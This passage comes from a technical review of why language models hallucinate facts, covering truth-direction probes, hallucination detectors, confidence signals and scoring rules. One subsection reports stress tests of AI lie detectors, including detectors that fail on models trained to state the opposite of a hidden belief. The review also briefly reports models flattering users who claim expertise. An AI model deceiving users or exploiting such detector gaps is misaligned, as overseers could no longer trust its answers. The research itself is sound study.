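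Simhi and colleagues also trained a classifier on hidden states to distinguish correct answers, errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge. Its accuracy was about 50 per cent in the milder settings and 60 to 70 per cent after false examples, compared with 33 per cent by chance. The hidden states therefore differ somewhat across the three cases, although the classifier may partly detect how familiar the question is.

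People make similar errors. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses this example to explain *semantic illusion*, its term for a model's wrong answer to a question that it can answer correctly in the same or equivalent words. Moses fits the biblical setting well enough for people to overlook the mistake, and Chicago similarly fits Obama well.

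### Recall against copying

The cases so far involved competition between two answers that a model might recall. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, instead studied competition between recall and copying from the prompt. In prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", recall favours "Apple" and copying favours "Google". GPT-2 gave the false token a higher score than the true one in 96 per cent of 10,000 prompts.

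Ortu and colleagues found two attention heads in GPT-2 that strongly opposed this result. These heads attended mainly to "Google" and lowered its score, rather than raising the score of "Apple". When the researchers multiplied the heads' attention to the false answer by 5, the true answer scored higher in 50 per cent of cases instead of 4 per cent.

These heads suppress copying whether or not the copied word is true. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested this by putting a true statement in the prompt and multiplying the heads' attention by 10. If the heads suppressed only false statements, this should not have reduced accuracy, but GPT-2 gave the right answer less than 70 per cent of the time.

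The result also depends on the model and the prompts. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found that changing the most influential heads in Llama 3.1 8B raised the share of true answers only from 15 to 22 per cent. In GPT-2, replacing the repeated sentence with a question raised the share from 5 to about 50 per cent without changing the heads. Many of the original prompts also gave the answer away, as when the product was the "Nintendo DS Lite".

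A false answer copied from the prompt isn't a factual hallucination in the sense used here. But the experiments show that two distinct mechanisms can contribute to the same logits, and that a component can determine which answer the model gives even if its activity doesn't depend on whether that answer is true.

### Another winner or a fault in selection

A model can score the right answer 0.1 logits above its closest rival in one case and 0.1 below it in another, with nearly identical hidden states and the same components. If these cases counted as different mechanisms, the mechanism would change whenever the margin crossed zero, although nothing else about the computation changes there. It is therefore more natural to treat near misses as the same process producing a different top answer. This fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that associated hallucinations and correct answers use nearly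 the same pathway.

Probably only a minority of the failures Ruscio and Thompson studied were near misses. In one Qwen model, removing the frequency direction improved the margin by about one logit on average compared with a random change, but the right token then won in only 2.2 per cent of failures. In many of the others, the model may not have learned the answer, since PopQA contains many obscure subjects. Describing those failures as "another winner" is misleading if the right answer had almost no support from anything the model had learned.

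The best case for a separate fault comes from questions that a model answers correctly in one layout but not in another. Layout has no bearing on where Obama was born, so a process that reliably selected the best-supported fact would give the same answer in both. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* offers some support for this view. It found that correct answers came with more activity both in the parts of the model it associates with retrieval and in those it associates with checking and understanding context. It interprets hallucination as a failure to coordinate these parts. However, the labels for the parts are also interpretations, and the pattern may again come mostly from guesses.

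In the transfers between layouts, feed-forward blocks in late layers could restore the right answer, but so could components in the middle layers, and late attention sometimes helped too. A distinct fault in selection would be easier to accept if one small set of components had restored the right answer across many questions and failed whenever the answer was wrong, but the transfers don't show this. An unhelpful layout seems to reduce support for the right answer at many points, which can be enough for the model to give a rival answer even if no single component has broken down.

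## Whether models represent truth, and what probes read

If a model's hidden states recorded whether an answer was true, a detector could use them to catch wrong answers, whatever caused them. Many researchers think they do, in the form of a truth direction, which is a direction in the space of hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. Others suspect that probes detect something that usually accompanies truth, such as familiar wording.

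### Computing a truth direction

The simplest method uses averages. An experimenter gives the model many true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Australia", and records the hidden state at each full stop. If μ₊ is the average for the true statements and μ₋ the average for the false ones, the direction is the *difference of means*:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

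The probe scores a new hidden state h by multiplying each entry of h by the matching entry of θ and adding the results, written h · θ. A higher score means the statement is more likely to be true.

A logistic probe learns a list of weights, w, from the same labelled examples. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) use this form:

probability that the statement is true = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · (h − μ)))

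Here μ is the average of all the hidden states in the training data. Training adjusts w until the probabilities fit the labels, and w then serves as the truth direction.

The two methods can give different directions. Suppose a hidden state had two numbers instead of thousands. A true statement adds 1 to the first number and a false one subtracts 1. A famous city also adds 2 to both numbers, and an obscure one subtracts 2 from both.

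| | Famous city | Obscure city |
|---|---|---|
| True statement | (3, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| False statement | (1, 2) | (−3, −2) |

The average is (1, 0) for the true statements and (−1, 0) for the false ones, so the difference of means is (2, 0). It gives the true statements scores of 6 and −2, and the false ones 2 and −6. The false statement about a famous city (2) therefore scores higher than the true statement about an obscure one (−2).

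A logistic probe would learn weights in the direction (1, −1), which cancel out fame. With weights of (1, −1), both true statements score 1 and both false ones score −1, which correspond to probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent. With weights of (3, −3), the probabilities would be 95 and 5 per cent.

The logistic probe is the better classifier here, but the difference of means is better for changing a hidden state. Adding (2, 0) to the false statement about a famous city gives (3, 2), the point for the true statement about a famous city. Adding (1, −1) instead gives (2, 1), which the probe also classifies as true, but the city now looks less famous. Marks and Tegmark (2023) use a similar argument in *The Geometry of Truth* to explain why difference-of-means directions had more effect on a model's output in their experiments, although other probes classified statements with similar accuracy.

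### Searching without labels

Both methods need someone to label the statements, and people make mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by using a logical property of truth: a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, has four steps:

1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the hidden state for each version.
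2. Subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state. Otherwise the probe could simply learn which word ends the text.
3. Use a logistic probe to turn the two states into p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" version is true, and p⁻, the probability that the "No" version is true.
4. Adjust the probe to minimise the average loss over all the questions.

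The loss for one question is

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The final probability of "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the first example.

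Across ten datasets, the method averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers, after a correction for bias towards one answer, and 83.7 per cent for a logistic probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This reduced UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the method's accuracy on that model went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The wrong answers mostly didn't mislead the other models, so this evidence that a model can hold a right answer while giving a wrong one comes from a single model.

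However, the loss doesn't refer to truth. Any property that belongs to exactly one version of each question gives a low loss, such as being the version that a character in the prompt agrees with. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge. The method used by Burns and colleagues also doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true", so they used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. Several of their datasets involved classifying the sentiment of a review or the topic of a news story, which is quite different from recalling a fact.

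### The early evidence

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported in 2023 that a classifier could distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's hidden states. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they used a small neural network with three hidden layers and tested it on two models with about 7 billion parameters each. They trained it on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by learning facts about one topic.

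In the same year, Kenneth Li and colleagues used truth directions to change a model's answers. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes their method, inference-time intervention. Li's team trained a logistic probe for each attention head and selected the heads with the most accurate probes. As the model answered, they shifted those heads' outputs along the difference of means to try to make the answers more truthful.

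Marks and Tegmark looked for the hidden states that a model uses to judge a statement. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt with two solved examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced one hidden state at a time with the corresponding state from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. The model's preference for "TRUE" over "FALSE" shifted when they replaced states at the city's name, at the end of the statement and its full stop, or at the end of the prompt. They concluded that the states at the end of the statement probably represent its truth.

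This representation seemed more general in larger models. In the 7-billion-parameter version, statements comparing two numbers clustered by superficial features, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter version, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the direction was the same for both kinds of statement.

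These experiments are good evidence that a model uses information about truth when asked to judge a statement, but they don't show that it uses the same information when it answers a question.

### Negation and close association

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on statements containing "not". This is a serious failure, because a classifier that had learned to detect truth should give a statement and its negation opposite labels.

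Poulis and colleagues examined the failure layer by layer in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on plain statements about cities was almost perfect on new ones from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0, so it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained on plain statements worked on negated ones too.

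The early-layer probes may have been detecting something like association, which Marks and Tegmark give as an example of a property that could be confused with truth. Paris and France are as closely associated in the false statement "Paris is not in France" as in the true statement "Paris is in France". Likewise, in LLaMA-2-70B, a statement's log-probability correlated positively with its truth for plain statements about cities (0.85) but negatively for negated ones (−0.63).

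Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed that models represent truth along two directions. One separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not", and the other reverses for statements that contain it. Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between the two changes with depth. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and the general one about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33 per cent, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. The two-direction account therefore seems to describe one stage of the model's computation.

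A probe that reads association would probably rate the false statement "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" as true, because Obama is closely associated with Chicago. Passing the negation test doesn't rule out that a probe reads association, since the false statements in these experiments mostly connect things with no special tie, such as Hanoi and Poland. A model can classify those statements and their negations correctly by combining association with the word "not", and still have no signal that separates Honolulu from Chicago as Obama's birthplace.

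### Transfer to other kinds of truth

If a model had a single representation of truth, a probe trained on one subject should work on others. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested this using the models' own answers. Their probes worked well at the end of the prompt, before the answer began, and best at the tokens that stated the answer, such as "Chicago" in a longer sentence. But when they trained a probe on one of ten datasets and tested it on another, it rarely did better than a simple measure based on logits. They concluded that a model has different signals of truthfulness for different skills.

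Truth directions also change with the wording of the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the truth directions were almost at right angles to the original ones. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered the statements themselves and concluded that representations of truthfulness depend on superficial resemblance to familiar text.

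Some failures of transfer matter less for factual recall. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts did poorly on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, and that probes trained on one-step sums did poorly on longer ones. Recalling a fact, such as where Obama was born, doesn't require counting or adding. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found a more relevant failure. Their probes transferred well to negated and combined statements but less well to trivia questions.

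Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a general direction can exist even when probes transfer poorly. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked on the others, but these probes all failed to detect cases in which the model changed its answer to please a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all five kinds and these cases together worked on all of them.

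The joint probe shows that one direction can separate true from false across all these cases, but the model need not have a single representation of truth. Suppose a model represents each statement as two numbers, with true statements about cities at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), and true statements about films at (0, 1) and false ones at (0, −1). The direction (1, 1) gives every true statement a score of 1 and every false one −1, even though truth depends on a different number for each subject. Ying and colleagues consider this possibility and favour a spectrum, on which a model has some directions that work for nearly all statements and others that work for only one kind.

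The variation between subjects is at least consistent across models. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) measured separate truth directions for different categories of statement in 14 small models. The directions were arranged similarly relative to one another in all 91 pairs of models, with an average agreement of 0.80 after correction for measurement error. If the differences between categories were only noise, this arrangement wouldn't be similar across models.

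### Truth, roles and lies

The newest tests try to separate truth from other differences between true and false answers. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 answers. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed, especially when the right and wrong answers came from the same character. A probe that detects the conspiracy theorist's prompt will look accurate if that prompt produces most of the false answers, but detecting the prompt doesn't help when all the answers share it.

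In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts led the models to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. But the three that used hidden states or output probabilities did much worse on models trained to hold a hidden belief and state the opposite. So detectors that improve with scale may still fail on kinds of falsehood absent from their training data.

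Because a hallucinating model may not have the true answer available, as a liar does, these results bear only indirectly on hallucination. They still suggest that scores from a single carefully built dataset can be misleading.

### Steering a model's answers

Steering can test whether a model uses a truth direction when it answers. Ying and colleagues ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the probability of the right answer with the probability of a wrong answer borrowed from another question. Both answers were of the same type, such as a person's name.

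Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5 per cent on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by about 7 per cent. Steering made almost no difference when the model had initially favoured the wrong answer. Where it did help, it lowered the probability of the wrong answer without raising that of the right one.

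These effects are too small to support the idea that hallucinations occur because a truth signal is too weak. The test was also fairly easy, since the wrong answer came from another question and wasn't the one the model would have given. The direction that predicts truth most widely had the wrong effect on answers. In Millière and Buckner's terms, it meets the information condition, but there is little sign that it meets the use condition when a model answers factual questions.

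### Judging a statement and monitoring an answer

Poulis and colleagues distinguish *input-truth*, the truth of a statement someone gives the model, from *output-truth*, the correctness of what the model produces. Detecting hallucinations requires assessing output-truth, but much of the evidence for truth directions concerns input-truth.

One difference between the two studies is when they probed the hidden state. Cheang and colleagues had little success with associated errors when they probed the state that produces the answer, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found hidden knowledge in states computed after a candidate answer. A state computed after the word "Chicago" can reflect a comparison between that city and what the model has stored about Obama's birthplace, but the state that produces the word comes before it.

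The false answers also differ. An experimenter can choose any false answer, and many choose one at random. If a model always outputs the most probable next word, its own false answers consist of words it ranked above every alternative, so they tend to fit the subject well, as correct answers do. A probe that measures how well an answer fits its subject could therefore be excellent at rejecting "Paris is in Australia" but still miss many of the model's own mistakes.

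### Two conflicting results from 2026

In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) tested hallucination detectors on compressed versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using four datasets of 400 items each. A linear probe on a single layer had an AUROC between 0.904 and 1.000, while detectors that compare repeated samples never exceeded 0.541.

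In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detectors on six datasets and found that most were close to chance after accounting for flaws in the data. The table shows the AUROC of four methods on Llama-3.3-70B. The first compares only the words of the answers. SAPLMA is a probe based on Azaria and Mitchell's, DRIFT is Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe of how hidden states change between layers, and HaloScope is a detector that needs no labels.

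| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | not measured |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| HaloScope | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who wrote the answers. All of Aiersilan's answers came from the datasets, usually as a right and a wrong answer to the same question. In *PARALLAX*, the HaluEval and TruthfulQA answers also came from the datasets, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the HaluBench and RAGTruth answers as freely generated. When they repeated the HaluEval test with the model's own answers, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. This is their most persuasive result, because the probe and the topic stayed the same.

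Supplied answers also made it impossible for Aiersilan's sampling detectors to succeed. These detectors draw new answers to the question and measure how much they vary, which doesn't show whether the supplied answer is right or wrong. Aiersilan acknowledges this and doesn't treat the low scores as a general weakness of sampling.

Two of Aiersilan's highest scores have other explanations. For HaluEval, the prompt included a passage containing the relevant knowledge, so the probe could detect a conflict between the passage and the answer, which is unfaithfulness to a document rather than factual hallucination. The perfect scores came from a synthetic dataset built from 78 facts about capitals, chemical symbols, books and planets. It has 200 true items, so many facts must appear more than once, and a random split would put some of them in both the training and test data.

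The gap between the two studies' results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is harder to explain. Both tested Llama-3.1-8B with supplied answers and a similar probe, yet Aiersilan's AUROC was 0.914 and Hussain and Kantarcioglu's was 0.656. Aiersilan reported the result from the best layer, but estimates that using a fixed layer would lower the AUROC by at most 0.02. The studies also differed in size, with 1,634 answers in the larger one and 400 in the other. Neither difference seems big enough to account for the gap, and some of it may come from how the researchers selected and processed the answers.

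*PARALLAX*'s words-only method measures how similar a wrong answer is to the reference answer, which a detector in ordinary use wouldn't have, so a high score doesn't prove that a probe relied on wording. Some of the paper's numbers also conflict. The text gives the words-only method a score of about 0.50 on HaluBench, but the results table lists 0.77. The text also reports that no detector exceeded 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the table lists one at 0.78.

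The failure on RAGTruth is also less relevant to factual hallucination, because that dataset tests whether an answer is faithful to supplied documents. On HaluBench, supervised probes, which learn from labelled answers, did well in all 12 models, with an average AUROC of about 0.88. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results therefore count mainly against detectors that work without labels. They also found poor transfer between datasets, with a DRIFT probe trained on HaluBench scoring only 0.595 on TruthfulQA. This suggests that even a successful probe learns something specific to its dataset.

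### Different states from the same process

If someone found a direction that separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones, including associated errors, on every subject and in every layout, that would show that the model's internal states indicate whether its answer is true. It still wouldn't show that a different process had produced the wrong answers.

In the invented example of Obama's birthplace, the mixed heads added 1.5 to Honolulu's logit when the model was right and 0.5 when it was wrong. A probe that read only this contribution would perfectly separate the right answer from the wrong one, even though the same components produced both, so evidence for a distinct process would have to come from causal interventions.

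If the direction appeared only after the answer, it might not reveal anything about how the model produced it. The model could output "Chicago" and then compare that word with what it had stored, as it would a statement from someone else. The probe would then be detecting this later check, which in Michaelian's terms is part of monitoring a memory rather than producing one.

No probe can detect every false answer, because an answer can become false while nothing inside the model changes. A truth direction can at best track what the training text supports, so it might well mark a widely repeated error, such as the claim that Edison invented the light bulb, as true.

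## Confidence signals and errors made with certainty

A hallucination detector could look for low confidence rather than a record of truth inside the model. This approach assumes that a model is less confident in its false answers than in its true ones. A confidence signal is any measure of how confident a model is. Researchers take these measures from the model's probabilities, its repeated answers, its statements about itself and its internal state.

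### Probability and agreement

The easiest confidence signal to compute is the probability of the answer's first token. In the invented example with three cities, "Honolulu" had a probability of 88 per cent and "Chicago" 12 per cent. Some researchers instead use the gap between the top two tokens, which is 76 percentage points here.

Both measures mix doubt about the fact with doubt about the wording. Asked simply where Obama was born, a model that always gives the right place might still divide its probability between "Honolulu" and "In Honolulu". Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced *semantic entropy* in 2023 to deal with this, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in 2024. The method draws several answers to one question and groups those that mean the same thing. The score is then

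semantic entropy = −(sum of p(c) × ln p(c) over all groups c)

where p(c) is the probability of group c, which one can estimate from the share of samples in it. If ten samples all name Chicago, there is one group with p = 1, and the score is 0 because ln 1 = 0. If the ten samples spread evenly over five cities, each group has p = 0.2, and the score is ln 5, or about 1.61.

Ten samples that all name Honolulu would also score 0, so semantic entropy can't distinguish a consistent error from a consistent correct answer. It works best on arbitrary errors. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that a model that lacks the knowledge to answer may give incompatible answers in separate samples. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday.

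### Stated confidence

Researchers can also ask a model how sure it is. The birthday question did this indirectly, by including an instruction for DeepSeek to answer only if it knew.

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had models choose between solving a question and passing it to a stronger model before attempting it. The models tended to overestimate their abilities, and prompting alone didn't reliably fix this.

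Yang and colleagues compared several signals from Qwen3-4B on mathematics questions, using macro F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that gives equal weight to the questions the model can solve and those it can't. Without extra training, the best method that used only the question scored 0.57. Signals taken from the model's answers scored higher, with 0.76 for the lowest token probability in one answer, 0.78 for agreement among five answers and 0.75 for semantic entropy. Training that rewarded the model for choosing correctly raised its self-assessment score to 0.80.

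A model's untrained statements about its limits can therefore be much less informative than its probabilities. But these results may not carry over to recalling a birthplace, because solving a mathematics problem takes several steps.

### Neurons that adjust confidence

In 2024, Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues described *entropy neurons*, which change a model's confidence while barely affecting which token it ranks first. Most neurons that influence the output raise or lower the logits of particular tokens. An entropy neuron writes mostly in directions that the final matrix maps close to zero, so it has almost no direct effect on any logit, but it makes the final hidden state longer. The model rescales that state to a standard size before computing the logits, which shrinks the part that the matrix uses and moves all the logits closer together.

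Suppose this halves the invented logits of 5, 3 and 0. The probabilities of "Honolulu", "Chicago" and "Portland" change from 88, 12 and 0.6 per cent to about 69, 25 and 6 per cent. "Honolulu" still ranks first, so a model that always takes the top token would give the same answer. A model that samples from these probabilities would produce "Chicago" about twice as often.

The mechanisms that control a model's confidence can therefore be partly separate from those that select its answer. Stolfo's team studied how entropy neurons regulate predictions in general, not whether they distinguish true answers from false ones, so the work doesn't show that these neurons detect hallucinations.

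Zhang, Hong and colleagues trained a classifier on hidden states to distinguish confident hallucinations from uncertain ones (*Bold Claims or Self-Doubt?*, 2025). The classifier works, which suggests that the internal states behind false answers differ with the model's confidence.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level of confidence. For example, 70 per cent of the answers to which it assigns a 70 per cent probability should be correct.

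Base models are often close to well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after its initial training and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee good error detection. A model that gave every answer a probability of 60 per cent and was right 60 per cent of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would have an AUROC of 0.5 for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

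A calibrated model can still make confident errors. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers with 90 per cent confidence and 1,000 with 30 per cent. It gets 100 of the first group wrong and 700 of the second, so one in eight of its errors comes with 90 per cent confidence. Confident errors alone are therefore not evidence of a special mechanism.

### Confident errors despite knowledge

Some confident errors are harder to explain, because the model can produce the right answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for these errors in seven models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. As in their earlier study of ignorance and error, they kept only trivia questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six. They then asked each question again, either in the voice of a child with a school project or within the story about two students taking a hard test.

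They measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the top two tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated equal-sized samples of right and wrong answers. Between 10 and 40 per cent of the wrong answers counted as certain by these thresholds. They had already discarded 10 to 45 per cent of the apparent errors because these might have been grading mistakes, such as a synonym of the right answer being marked wrong.

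Training models to follow instructions made them more certain of their errors. In the child setting, the base Mistral model assigned a probability of 0.5 or more to about 20 per cent of its errors, while the version trained to follow instructions assigned 0.9 or more to about the same share. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model was at least as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter one.

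As the calibration example shows, such percentages could arise even if nothing unusual were happening. The better evidence is that the same questions tended to produce confident errors in both settings. Simhi and colleagues took the questions with confident errors in at least one setting and calculated the share that had them in both. When they measured confidence by token probability, this overlap was 18 to 36 per cent, compared with 3 to 13 per cent for random sets of errors of the same size. Random fluctuations in confidence wouldn't produce this difference, but a strong association between the subject and a wrong answer might, because it would persist when the wording changed.

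The student story is a questionable test, though. It describes Alice as the smarter student, makes Bob the one who answers, and advises guessing over leaving a blank. A model that continues the story with a wrong answer may be accurately predicting what Bob would write. The child setting has no such character to imitate, so its errors are more convincing evidence.

In a follow-up paper, *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found a similar rate of confident errors despite knowledge, 9 to 43 per cent. When they steered the models' hidden states towards correct answers, they removed up to 22 per cent of errors made despite knowledge, but less than 8 per cent of errors from ignorance. They reason that steering can help only if the model already has the fact. The result supports their distinction between the two kinds of error, although steering left most errors of both kinds uncorrected.

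### Repeated errors in larger models

Agreement between samples also misses many errors in much stronger models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tried a simple check on four leading models from 2025, using the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and withheld the answer if they weren't.

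The paper reports each model's score with and without a one-point penalty for errors. Subtracting one from the other gives the share of wrong answers:

| Model | Correct, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

The share of wrong answers fell by about two thirds in three of the models, but by only one third in Claude Opus 4.5. The remaining errors are those that the model repeated or wrongly classified as consistent. Some of the repetition is due to chance, since a model that names Chicago 60 per cent of the time will name it twice in a row 36 per cent of the time. The table therefore probably overstates how many errors the models would have repeated in all ten of ten samples.

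### Why one objective produces true and false answers

The argument in Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper, that training produces errors even from error-free text, rests on a bound that links producing statements to sorting them. Let V be the set of valid statements that a model might plausibly produce, and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| for the number of statements in each. Half of the sorting test consists of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the kind of text the model learns to imitate. The other half consists of errors drawn at random from E. The model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

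error rate ≥ 2 × missorting rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model produces an error. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution each give to the statements the model accepts.

The proof treats two kinds of misclassification separately. One kind is an error that the model accepts as valid. Each such error has a probability above 1/|E| of appearing in the model's output but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model produces these errors at least twice as often as they occur in the test.

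The other kind of missorting is rejecting valid statements. If δ is small, the model gives the rejected statements about as much total probability as the training distribution does. The model gives each rejected statement a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the total must be on errors.

Brenda Johnston's birthday shows how close the bound can be to the actual error rate. Suppose the model has no information about her and gives all 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability, 1/365, is slightly lower, so the model rejects them all. This is correct for the wrong dates but not for the true date, which makes up half the test, so the missorting rate is 1/2. Since the model accepts no dates, δ is 0. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73 per cent, and the model's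 actual error rate, 364/365, is the same to two decimal places.

Training tends to keep δ small. If the model gave the accepted statements too much probability overall, scaling down all their probabilities would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such corrections. A model that always answered "I don't know" would have a large δ, because it would give all its probability to a reply that makes up much less of the training text.

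Kalai and colleagues treat a small δ as a weak form of calibration, but δ concerns how well the model imitates text. A model that declined whenever it was less than 75 per cent sure could have a large δ even if its confidence matched its accuracy perfectly. They can therefore say without contradiction that good imitation leads to errors and, in a summary for OpenAI, that hallucinations are not inevitable.

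### Facts that appear once

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the bound depends on how many of them appear exactly once in the training text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave an earlier form of this result. The 2025 paper extends it to models that respond to prompts and can decline to answer.

The argument relies on a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating what a sample has missed. If 20 of the first 100 birds that someone records belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 per cent. Likewise, if many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others probably never appear. A model would have to guess those even if it had memorised every birthday in the text, so the argument does not depend on the model forgetting facts it has seen only once.

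If s is the share of the N training examples that contain a fact appearing only once, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, then with a probability of at least 99 per cent

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If s is 20 per cent, |E| is 364 and δ is 0, the bound is about 18 per cent for 100 million training examples but only about 8 per cent for 1 million. "At least a fifth" is therefore approximately right only for very large training sets.

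The bound is uninformative about facts that appear many times, such as the names of capital cities, which models rarely get wrong. References to books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, yet models have often invented them. The 2026 paper suggests that the models may represent such facts poorly. Its example of poor representation is an old type of program that predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", the program uses only "out of", so it can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind". A model that responded strongly to Obama's tie with Chicago and only weakly to the verb "born" would have a similar weakness.

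This theory explains unassociated hallucinations best, and it predicts they should come with low confidence. A model that has learned only to imitate text, and has no information about Johnston's birthday, should spread its probability over many dates. The sentence it produces looks confident because it has to contain one date and doesn't show the probability the model gave to the others. Confident errors need a further explanation, such as a misleading association or later training that distorts the model's confidence.

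### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues think that tests of language models encourage guessing. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On those nine tests, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer.

They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and scoring it as follows: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is right with probability p can then expect to score

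p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is above zero only if p is above 0.75. An answer with a 90 per cent chance of being right is worth 0.6 points on average, while one with a 60 per cent chance costs 0.6. The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for this case as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile above 67 per cent. The 2026 version gives it correctly as 3.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in human exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, so that a model can adjust to it. In the SimpleQA experiment, withholding inconsistent answers lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the method raised every model's score. With a stated penalty of 1 point, for example, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

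However, the models adjusted only partly. They declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

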